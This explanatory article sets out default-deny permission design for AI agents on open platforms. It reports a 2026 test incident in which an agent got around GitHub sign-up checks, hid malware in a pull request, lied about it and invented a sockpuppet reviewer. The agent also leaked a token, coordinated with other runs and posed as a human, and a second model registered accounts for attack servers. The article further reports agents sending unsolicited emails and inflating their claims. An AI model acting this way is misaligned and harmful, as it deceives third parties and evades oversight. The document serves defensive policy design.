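# Default-deny policies for AI agents on open platforms: creating accounts, messaging strangers and writing in public

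## What default-deny means for agents in public settings

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. An agent with internet access can do much of what a person can do online, including things that involve strangers, such as registering an account on a forum, writing to a programmer who has never heard of the agent's owner, or publishing software that other people will download and run. Under a default-deny policy, an agent may not create identities, send unsolicited messages or write in public unless someone has expressly allowed that action for a stated purpose.

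An open platform is an online service where strangers can register, contact each other or publish, such as GitHub (where programmers host and discuss code), a wiki, a social network or email. An agent's operator is the company or person who runs it and configures what it may do. A third party is anyone affected by the agent's action who neither runs the agent nor asked for the action. The case for default-deny rests mostly on how agents affect third parties.

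### From model output to outside effect

A language model only produces output, so other software has to carry out any action, such as sending an email. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this process. The operator's application sends the model a user's request and a list of available tools with the inputs each one takes. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The application runs the operation, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model's reply contains no tool request.

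Suppose an agent's task requires a comment on a bug report in a public software project. The model outputs a request that specifies the commenting tool, the bug report and the text. At this point, the comment is still just text on the operator's own system. The operator's application then sends it to GitHub with a credential, a secret token that identifies the account. GitHub checks the token, publishes the comment and notifies everyone who follows the report.

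A permission check can sit at any link in this chain. The operator can leave the commenting tool off the list so that the model can't call it. If the tool is listed, the application can check each request against a set of rules before running it, or hold it until a person has reviewed it. The credential can be read-only, in which case GitHub rejects the comment whatever the application sends. A network rule can block the outgoing request, and GitHub can apply its own rules. The model may also decline to make the request in the first place because its training discourages it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly distinguishes four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The company treats each part as a possible point of oversight, and warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained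 model through a tool that permits too much.

One refusal is enough to stop an action if the action has to pass through the point of refusal. General-purpose tools make this hard to ensure. If an operator withholds an email tool but supplies a browser, the agent can still write an email on a webmail page. A few tools also give the operator's application no chance to intervene. Web search, page fetching and code execution can run on Anthropic's servers, and the application is usually notified of the call only after the result is available. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether to enable those tools.

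### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

Default-deny comes from computer security. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for systems that many people share. The second is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless someone has decided to allow it, and the designer's job is to find the conditions under which it should be allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to get in from outside and people inside may use only in an emergency.

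Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it, and a default of no permission covers the ones they missed. Second, faults are easier to detect. If a mechanism that grants permission is faulty, it tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person's complaint reveals the fault. A fault in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in instead, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

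That asymmetry is sharper on open platforms than it was on a shared computer in 1975. An operator whose rules are too tight probably finds out the same day, because the agent stalls. If the rules are too loose, the agent finishes its task but posts where it should not have. The first person to notice is a stranger who has no connection to the operator who could correct the mistake, and who may have no idea whom to complain to.

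Least privilege, another of the eight principles, limits how much access to grant once some access is allowed. Every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent that answers customers' questions needs to be able to reply to people who have written in, but not to write to anyone else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the principle to agents. Its two examples of violations are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

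Together, the two principles produce the grant, which is permission for a stated action with limits on its target, number or time. A grant might cover one comment on one bug report, posted from the operator's existing account before Friday. Someone other than the agent has to issue it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors would bar agents from changing their own privileges. They would let one agent delegate to another only with approval, or with both an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

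Permissions also have to stay current. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access for authority, and were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The agencies say the same fault in agents lets an attacker exploit an outdated "allow" if the system works out permissions only once, at start-up. The risk exists even without an attacker, because an agent allowed to comment on one project in the morning may still have that permission in the afternoon, when it is working on something else.

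The 1975 principles apply imperfectly to agents in one respect. When an ordinary program is refused, it usually halts with an error that draws attention. An agent may instead look for another way to reach its goal, so the refusal may go unnoticed. What the agent does after a refusal therefore matters, and the agencies recommend configuring agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

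### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist names what an agent may use and a blocklist names what it may not, so they differ in how they treat anything new. Suppose an operator wants an agent to read technical documentation and stay off social networks, and blocklists every social network that comes to mind. The following week a new one opens, where anyone can register in seconds. The agent can use it because nobody has added it to the blocklist. An allowlist of documentation sites would keep the agent out, because the new network isn't on it. But it would also keep the agent out of a new documentation site that it needs, until someone added that site by hand.

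Security standards for ordinary software already rank default-deny above default-allow. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of requirements from the US standards agency NIST, calls default-allow "deny-by-exception" and default-deny "deny-all, permit-by-exception". NIST considers the second the stronger policy for controlling which programs may run. A control in NIST's wider catalogue, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires the stronger policy and also requires organisations to review and update the list of permitted programs. That review matters for agents because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn, an incomplete or outdated allowlist can give them more access than anyone intended.

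How specific a list's entries are matters at least as much as whether it is an allowlist or a blocklist. An allowlist of tools whose only entry is "browser" permits nearly everything on the web that doesn't require a credential the agent lacks. To restrict creating accounts, messaging strangers and writing in public, the entries must specify addresses, recipients or kinds of action. Blocklists are still useful within an allowlist. For example, an operator can allow GitHub but block its registration page. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, along with deny lists as hard constraints.

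### The three capabilities

Identity creation means registering a new account, mailbox, persona or credential that others will take for a separate actor. For example, an agent creates an identity when it signs up to GitHub under an invented name. Logging in to an account that the operator registered and handed over does not count, because no new actor has appeared and the operator is responsible for what the account does. Generating a second access key inside the operator's account does not count either, because the platform attributes both keys to the same account holder.

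Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity to which a system grants authorisations a "principal", and described it as the unit of accountability. An agent that registers its own account adds a principal that nobody has agreed to answer for. The agencies' advice that developers should give each agent a distinct cryptographic identity does not create the same problem, because the agent does not issue the identity to itself. The organisation binds the identity to an authorised role, enters it in a registry and denies access to any agent missing from that registry.

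A message is unsolicited if the recipient has not asked for it and has no existing exchange with the operator that covers it. An email to a programmer whose address the agent found by searching is clearly unsolicited. Replies in an existing thread are harder to classify. If a customer asks when her order will ship, her question covers the agent's answer in the same thread, but not a discount offer the agent adds there a month later or a copy of the answer sent to three of her colleagues. An operator can therefore write a workable "replies only" rule into software, but the rule can allow messages that are unsolicited under this definition.

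Public writes are actions that leave content or changes where people outside the operator's organisation can see or use them, such as editing a wiki page or uploading a package (a bundle of code for others to install) to a public registry. Saving a private draft in the operator's own mailbox is not a public write, because nobody receives it until someone sends it. Private drafting is therefore the natural fallback under default-deny, since the agent can do nearly all the work and leave the last step to a person. But a draft proposal to change code in a public GitHub repository is a public write, even though it is called a draft, because anyone can see it as soon as the agent files it.

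Some actions fall under two of these definitions. A comment on a public bug report is a public write, but it also goes to the inboxes of people who follow the report. An operator who permits public writes has often also permitted messages to strangers without thinking about it.

### Why these three

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe hypothetical agents that delete firewall logs at a malicious insider's request or let an attacker approve payments. These actions are worse than posting a comment, but the loss falls first on the organisation that chose to run the agent. It could weigh the risk beforehand, keep backups and narrow the agent's access. A volunteer who maintains free software has no such chance to prepare for an email from someone else's agent. She can delete it only after it has arrived and taken up her time.

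The effects also outlast the session. An account the agent registered still exists after the task ends, and anyone who finds its credentials may be able to use it. The platform can close the account fairly easily once it knows about it, but nobody can unsend an email that someone has read, and taking a package off a registry doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

These reasons also apply to some other actions, such as breaking into a stranger's server, which harms a third party and may do more lasting damage than any forum post. But laws and company rules already forbid break-ins. Millions of people lawfully register accounts, write to others and publish every day, so a rule against evidently harmful behaviour would not stop an agent from doing the same. Whether a particular message is welcome depends on the recipient and the context, which an operator can seldom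 judge in advance. Fail-safe defaults exist for cases like this that have not been considered sufficiently. In the trade press, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* similarly recommends restricting access to the internet, email, code repositories and file transfer by default, with human approval for code changes and external communications. On new identities, it recommends only that organisations log identity changes.

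Creating accounts, messaging strangers and writing in public build on each other. Many platforms require an account to post or send messages, so an agent that can register can soon do both. An account also adds credibility, because a message from a named user with a profile looks like a message from a person, and a second account can vouch for the first. In July 2026 an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used invented identities in a similar way to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

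Creating accounts, messaging strangers and publishing each need a separate rule. An agent barred only from creating accounts can still message strangers and publish under the operator's name if it has access to the operator's account. This is an improvement, since recipients can tell whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't reduce the number of messages they receive.

### Who can set the default

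Four parties can make an agent refuse by default, and their reach differs. The model's developer influences the model's behavior wherever it runs, because it trains the model. A developer that also sells finished products decides what permission settings they offer. In Anthropic's Claude apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. Tool makers choose what a tool can do when it is first installed. An email tool, for example, could ship with drafting enabled and sending switched off until the operator turns it on.

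Operators have the most detailed control, because they choose the tools, hold the credentials and know the task. They can also change the rules quickly. AISI, which runs agents to test them, now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access.

A platform can set terms for every agent that uses it, whoever built or runs the agent, but only on its own service. It is also the only one of the four likely to have any relationship with the third party. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors wrote for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, not for the platforms where those agents act.

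Any one party can stop an action by refusing it, so one careful party can make up for several careless ones. But each party can also leave the job to the others. For example, a tool maker might ship an email tool with every function switched on and expect operators to turn off what they don't need. An operator might install it unchanged, assuming the maker chose sensible settings, while the developer relies on both. The agent then has permission to message strangers, even though nobody decided to grant it.

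## Creating accounts and identities

### What an account gives an agent

An account outlasts the session in which an agent registered it, so a later session can log in and keep using the same profile, stored files and messages. The operator may not know the account exists, and then nobody will think to close it.

Registering a new account also lets an agent start over after a ban. Platforms enforce most of their rules against accounts, by suspending them, capping how much each one can post, or holding back contributions from new ones. Someone banned from an account with ten years of history loses something valuable, but an agent that can register again loses only the time it takes to open a replacement.

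Extra accounts look like extra people. A sockpuppet is an extra account that its operator presents as an independent person. People used sockpuppets long before language models, but maintaining several personas by hand takes effort. With a language model, an operator can give each account a different voice with little extra effort.

### What sign-up checks establish

Platforms use several checks at registration, and each establishes something different. A confirmation email shows that the registrant controls a mailbox, but not who the registrant is, and the mailbox may be another account that the agent opened. A code sent to a phone shows control of a number. Numbers usually cost money, so this check mainly limits how many accounts one actor can afford, and it may leave a record that can be traced to a customer. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, applies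 only at registration, so it can't establish who will use the account later.

Terms of service make someone responsible for an account and give the platform grounds for closing it, but they don't verify anything. GitHub's terms, in effect since 27 April 2026, require a human to create each account and prohibit accounts registered by bots. The registrant must supply a valid email address, but must give a real name only for a paid account or when accepting the terms for a company.

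None of these checks shows that two accounts belong to different people, and they don't reliably keep agents out. In AISI's tests in July 2026, agents registered with GitHub and several other services, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

Failing to register an account can stop an agent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated security exercises in which models could attack outsiders. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 abandoned an attack on a software project after failing to get a mailbox or a GitHub account. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs. A language model simulated GitHub and other services, so these runs can't show how often real sign-up checks would stop an agent.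 They do suggest that some agents stop because registration is difficult, not because they regard a false identity as off limits. Those agents would presumably go further where registration was easier.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents inventing identities comes from a security exercise that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

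In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. Both of Sol's occurred in a single run, and AISI reported none in the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures are not a fair comparison of the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions, and that AISI has not established that it tested Mythos 5 and Sol under matching conditions.

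#### The malicious proposal and the invented reviewer

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. In *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the security company Socket, Gooding describes how it began. Mythos 5 searched the public internet for terms from the exercise's fictional setting and happened to find two real developers and a real GitHub project, none of them connected to AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install the project's next release, and set out to get malicious code into that release.

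A Mythos 5 agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks to register an account, then filed a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) containing a working bug fix with malware hidden behind it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer about the malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. The agent denied this, replaced the code and rewrote the public history of its changes.

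The agent then used a second account it had created to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong with it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the model's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

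Demir told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

The agent also used false identities that were not GitHub accounts. It sent the developers five file transfers under invented names, and it left an imitation of an automated notice to tell any AI agent reading it that the change had been approved. A rule that only blocked registration pages might not have stopped either action, because an agent can create a persona just by entering a false name in a form.

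#### Credentials left for other agents

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted the access token for its GitHub account. iTnews says it did this so that other agents on the same test would find the token, but The Hacker News and Gooding say its malicious software needed the token to communicate through GitHub. Agents in three other runs, including the Sol run, found and used the token.

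AISI had isolated these runs from one another, but the shared account gave them a way to communicate. The original agent left the exposed token in place and wrote instructions for the other agents. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, it explained how to avoid using up the account's shared allowance of requests and asked the others to share any solutions they found. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent posed as a human to appeal, according to Gooding.

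#### Sol's registrations

iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six outside providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which can make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. The model used the accounts to put a malicious server online for an attack, which failed.

It is unclear what Sol had been told about using the internet. OpenAI says that both of Sol's actions consisted of going online in ways its prompt prohibited, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian-language report that cites Reuters. AISI says one cause of the incident was the lack of specific instructions about internet use and social engineering. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the instructions differed between runs.

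#### Discovery and caveats

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff found the malicious pull request and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They reviewed all 122 runs and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, so a stranger and a maintainer had to catch the malicious code. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

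AISI notes that it deliberately gave the agents internet access and that none of them broke out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests. The public can't get either tested model in that configuration. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

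Some prompts were also wrong. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the instructions prohibited the intended way into the network, so the agent had reason to think it couldn't complete the task without breaking the rules. But in other runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even with the correct instructions.

AISI was also unsure how far the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. The agent's reasoning contained evidence for both views, and AISI had only summaries of that reasoning for its first analysis. Järviniemi and colleagues later examined the question by replaying the incident in simulation.

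These caveats limit what the incident can show about ordinary use, but they matter less to whether agents should be allowed to register accounts by default. The agent invented a reviewer without being told to, because an endorsement would help with the task, and nothing in its setup prevented it from opening another account. AISI's staff would have had to foresee the fake reviewer to prohibit it specifically, but a rule against creating any identity without permission would have covered it if the rule was enforced.

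### One account or several

A hypothetical example shows how much difference extra accounts can make. Suppose a software project accepts a change once two independent reviewers approve it. Each reviewer misses well-hidden malware one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, so the chance that both miss it is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred.

An agent limited to one declared account can propose a malicious change, but it needs approval from two real people. If it can open a second account and pose as a reviewer, it needs only one real person to make a mistake, and its chance of success rises to one in ten. With a third account, it can supply both approvals itself and is certain to succeed. Requiring five approvals would not help for long, because the agent could open more accounts. Because the project's rule counts accounts, it works only if each one belongs to a different person.

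The calculation probably understates the danger when one real reviewer remains. That reviewer can see that someone else has already approved the change, so they may look less carefully. Demir had found malware and still wavered when a second account disagreed with him.

Projects can partly protect themselves against this by counting approvals only from reviewers they have chosen. In the AISI incident, the second account was not a chosen reviewer, so it could only try to persuade the maintainer. The Hacker News reports that GitHub also held back the automated checks on the agent's pull request because the request came from a first-time contributor. But these measures restrict all new accounts, including those of honest newcomers.

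Limiting an agent to one declared account keeps other people's checks on it effective. A maintainer can see everything the account has done in one place, and blocking that account removes the agent. The limit does not stop the agent from proposing bad code or posting nonsense.

Some tasks require several accounts. For instance, an agent testing a chat application may need two users who can message each other. The operator can allow this on a private test copy of the application, where no outsider will mistake the accounts for real people.

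### Accounts that someone answers for

An agent that is not allowed to register accounts can still use one that a person has set up for it. Three arrangements are common, and each leaves different problems unsolved.

The operator can register an account for the agent and name itself on the profile. A programmer who receives a comment from "Example Ltd's documentation agent" then knows what wrote it and whom to complain to. The agent's work also stays separate from that of the company's employees, so the operator can close the account without locking anyone out. This arrangement relies on the operator's honesty, because a dishonest operator can register several accounts under invented names as easily as an agent can. It also relies on keeping the account's credentials safe. In the AISI incident, one exposed token let agents from several runs act through the same account, and an outsider would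 have had no obvious way to tell them apart. An agent that can read its own token can leak it, which is a reason to store credentials where the agent can't see them.

GitHub has formal rules for a similar arrangement, which it calls a machine account. Under GitHub's current terms, an individual human sets up the account, accepts the terms on its behalf, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. The account may perform only automated tasks. Several people may direct it, but its owner remains ultimately responsible. A person may have one free personal account and one free machine account.

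These rules settle who is responsible, but the account terms do not require the profile to identify the account as a machine or name its owner. An operator who wants strangers to know they are dealing with an agent has to label the account. The one-account limit applies only to free accounts, so it does less to restrain an operator who is willing to pay.

The third arrangement is delegated access, in which the agent acts through the user's own account. It suits private work such as sorting a mailbox, and it creates no new identity. The user stays responsible for what the agent does. GitHub, for example, holds account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts. But other people will assume that the user wrote whatever the agent writes. If the agent sends a curt reply to a colleague, she will think that the user was curt. The user agreed to let the agent write, but the colleague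 can't tell that it did. Having the user approve each message before it is sent reduces this problem, because the user then at least adopts the words. A visible note that an agent wrote the message addresses it more directly.

Delegated access also gives the agent the user's reputation and permissions. Maintainers who are suspicious of a new account will trust one that has contributed good code for years. If the user can approve changes to the project, the agent may be able to as well.

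Combining these arrangements can recreate the two-reviewer problem even if the agent registers no accounts. Suppose a developer has a personal account and a machine account, as GitHub allows, and gives an agent access to both. The agent could propose a change from the machine account and approve it from the personal one. To prevent this, a grant should specify which account the agent may use for a task and exclude the others.

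### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

People can learn little about an agent from its account name. Several researchers have proposed adding an identifier that would provide more information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an identifier that indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it. An attached "agent card" would hold further information.

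*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to instances of AI systems, such as a particular chat session, much as one can identify a particular Boeing 747 rather than just the model. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it. The paper describes identifiers as most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by contacting real humans.

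In the AISI incident, agents from several runs shared one GitHub account. Separate identifiers for each instance could have shown which run did what, if the agents had been unable to act without them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that identifiers could also help in responding to incidents, by letting someone intervene against the agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict a single program by its process number.

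Identifiers show which agent is acting, but not whether anyone gave it permission. Authenticated delegation is meant to show this through a credential that the user or organisation issues to the agent. Others can verify the credential, which shows on whose behalf the agent acts and what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building this on two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect adds proof of the user's identity.

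One difficulty is making an agent's identifier usable outside the system that issued it. South and colleagues distinguish local identifiers, which identify an agent within one organisation's domain, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can use to refer to it. The identifiers that login providers now assign to applications are local. If a global identifier mapped onto a local one, a stranger could ask the agent's home organisation to confirm that the agent exists.

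Companies have begun to build similar mechanisms for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate for a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. The paper itself proposes checking an agent's authority against the organisation's current records before each action, then issuing a single-use credential. Under the same approach to public writing, an agent would get a credential for one comment on one bug report and could not reuse it for a second comment.

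*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. If an identifier lets a maintainer find the person responsible for an agent, a harasser could find that person too, unless the platform holds the name and discloses it only after a complaint.

The larger limitation is that an agent can leave the identifier off. A service that deals only with agents can turn away any that lack one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is harder for a service that also deals with other kinds of users. Most people on GitHub have no agent identifier either, so a missing one doesn't distinguish an agent from a person. The invented reviewer in the AISI incident would have looked just as human even if every honest agent on the site had carried a label. To expose such an account by its credentials, a platform would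 have to ask its human users for proof as well, and many of them have good reasons to stay anonymous. Operators can spare everyone else that burden by preventing their own agents from registering accounts.

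## Sending messages to people who did not ask for them

### Replies, known contacts and strangers

Much of an email agent's work is answering people who wrote to its operator first and so asked for a reply. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes users who let an agent read their whole inbox, draft some answers for approval and send others on its own.

A known contact already deals with the operator and can expect messages about those dealings. A café's bread supplier can expect orders, corrections to orders and questions about invoices, even in a new email thread, but has not agreed to receive the café's newsletter. Even messages of a kind she agreed to can come too often. Willison describes an agent that managed a café and, after making a mistake, often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Operators therefore need to limit how often an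 agent writes as well as whom it writes to.

Everyone else is a stranger, including people whose addresses are easy to find. Publishing an address can invite certain messages. A company that lists a security contact, for example, has asked for reports of security problems. But an address in a software project's history only credits the author of a change, and doesn't invite anyone to write. The operator's permission can't replace the recipient's consent, because the message takes the recipient's time.

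### The AI Village emails of December 2025

Sage, a US non-profit, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account. On 22 December 2025 the organisers told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to the project's own report, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

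The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to people they had never dealt with. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The tally of acts reached 157 by Christmas Day, and AI Digest puts the total number of emails in the hundreds. These figures are approximate because a language model wrote the day-by-day summary, which the site warns may contain inaccuracies.

The agents carefully checked that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice and that each email appeared in the Sent folder, but they should have checked whether the recipients were pleased. Hardly any recipients confirmed that they were. The summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. One agent even told an educational non-profit that no reply was needed, although the act could count only if the recipient replied.

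Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how the email that drew the most attention was sent. On Christmas Day, Opus found an email address for Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, in the record of a code change. About six minutes later, it sent him six paragraphs of thanks. The email named the model as its sender and included a notice that the recipient was interacting with an AI system. Pike responded with a furious public post. Dan Abramov, a software developer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, creator of the Python language, replied "Stop."

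On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents dropped the emails and began preparing contributions to open-source projects, so the organisers also barred pull requests and comments on GitHub.

The organisers had seen similar behaviour before. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes two weeks in which four Claude agents attempted to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The charity Heifer International declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built, but one agent told the others that the reply was "social proof" of the tool's value. Over dozens of emails, the agents inflated this into a claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying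 it worldwide. In a separate campaign for a puzzle game, agents made up user numbers and testimonials from teachers. Their emails typically became inaccurate after five to ten messages, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent only seven, stayed truthful.

Willison argues that the organisers were at fault for letting agents email strangers without human review. He considers the errors secondary, since agents will obviously make mistakes. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the organisers probably should have changed the instructions sooner, though he thought the emails had wasted very little time.

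Willison first thought that disabling the agents' email accounts would be better than giving them an instruction. He then realised that an agent with unrestricted computer use could register for free webmail elsewhere, so the organisers had to tell the agents not to send unsolicited emails even if they disabled the accounts. By April 2026 the project had added a tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026).

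### Why consent matters more than tone

The email to Pike was polite, open about its origin and credited him with work he had done, so better writing would probably not have made it any less annoying to him.

Tone is also a poor test because the agent would be judging whether a message it wrote itself is kind enough to send. Consent depends on whether the recipient has written to the operator or otherwise asked to hear from it, which software can often look up.

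People sometimes welcome emails from strangers, so consent can't be the only test of good manners. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) doesn't object to cold emails that are sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. He objects to people who have an AI email 500 writers and video makers and pretend to take a close interest in each one's work. Under default-deny, a person can still contact a particular stranger and have an agent draft the message, but a person has to choose the recipient and take responsibility for that choice.

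### What a message costs

Suppose an operator runs ten agents that each send 30 messages a day, and each message takes two minutes to open, read and dismiss. Together, recipients lose 10 × 30 × 2 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, a day. If a message costs one cent to produce and send, the operator pays $3 a day.

For a single experiment, the arithmetic supports Binksmith. At two minutes each, 157 emails take recipients a little over five hours in total, spread across many people. The burden becomes a problem when many operators do the same thing. The AI Village agents favoured famous programmers, and other agents with the same goal would probably choose many of the same people. If 1,000 operators each ran an agent that sent Pike one thank-you email, he alone would lose more than 33 hours.

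Low sending costs also make very poor targeting worthwhile. Suppose each successful pitch is worth $10 to the sender. At one cent a message, the sender breaks even if one message in 1,000 succeeds, while the other 999 recipients lose about 33 hours in total if each spends two minutes on the message. If the sender instead spends ten minutes researching and writing each email, and values that time at $30 an hour, each message costs $5. The sender then needs one success in every two messages to break even, and so has a strong reason to write only to people who are likely to be interested.

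Personal detail in a message used to be some evidence that the sender had put effort into it. An agent can now supply that detail with almost no work from the sender, so recipients have less reason to trust it. Sloan complains that agent-written messages make it harder for sincere people to get others to consider their projects.

### A send policy, step by step

An operator can turn the consent test into a procedure that runs between the agent and the mail server, in code that the agent can't change. The agent proposes a message, and the code takes these steps:

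1. **Resolve the recipients.** List every address in the "to", "copy" and "blind copy" fields, expand any groups, and check each recipient separately.
2. **Check the lists.** Refuse the message if any recipient has asked not to hear from the operator again. Otherwise, mark as approved any recipient on the allowlist for this task.
3. **Check for a thread.** For each remaining recipient, search the operator's mail records for a message from that person in the same thread. The agent's own statement that it is replying doesn't count.
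4. **Apply a rate limit.** Count recent messages to each recipient, and the total across all of the operator's agents. If the limit applied only to each agent separately, ten agents could send ten times as much.
5. **Send, hold or refuse.** Send the message if every recipient passes and the count is within the limit. If not, hold it as a private draft for a person to look at. Refuse it outright if the task involves no correspondence at all.

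Suppose the agent answers a customer's question about her order and copies in a courier whose address it found on the web. The customer passes at the third step because she started the thread. The courier isn't on any list and has never written, so the code holds the whole message. An employee removes the courier and sends the answer. Under the same policy, the thank-you email to Pike would have stayed in the drafts folder, and van Rossum's "Stop" would have put him on the do-not-contact list.

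The thread check would also allow an unrelated offer sent to the same customer later. An operator can reduce this problem by closing threads to the agent after, say, two weeks, or by having a person or a classifier compare the new message with the old one.

### Where the policy breaks

The code can check the address an agent writes to, but not always who will read the message. If a supplier leaves her job, her employer may forward her mail to a successor or a shared inbox. The address stays on the allowlist even though the person who agreed to the exchange has left. Entries should therefore expire, and sensitive messages need a fresh check of who will receive them.

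Mailing lists are harder because one address can reach thousands of subscribers, and an outside sender usually can't see who they are. Someone who asks a question on a list wants an answer, but the other subscribers have agreed only to the list's ordinary traffic, not to an agent answering every question. Many lists also keep a public archive. An operator can treat posts to a list as public writes and require a separate grant for them.

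Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, can give the agent an address and a reason to write to it. An allowlist is a good defence if only the operator can edit it, but it fails if the agent can save new contacts that the software then trusts. Checking that a message replies to an existing thread offers less protection, because an attacker can write first and make the agent's answer a genuine reply. Consent rules protect recipients from unwanted messages, so they don't stop the agent from sending the operator's data to an attacker who wants it.

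An agent can send confidential data to an approved recipient too, by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. Rate limits do little to prevent this, since one attachment can hold a whole customer database. Software that scans outgoing mail can recognise a card number more easily than a paraphrase of a confidential plan. It is safer to let the agent read only what its task requires, so that an agent answering public enquiries, for example, has no access to payroll files.

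An agent may also bypass the mail tool. In the AISI incident, an agent reached developers through file-transfer services under invented names. In September 2026, Schneier published an email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender claimed to be an autonomous agent that had set up its own mail server, and said that receiving servers had accepted six of its seven messages. Schneier acknowledges that a person may have been posing as an agent. If the account is true, a check inside an ordinary email tool would have stopped none of the messages.

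### The legal minimum

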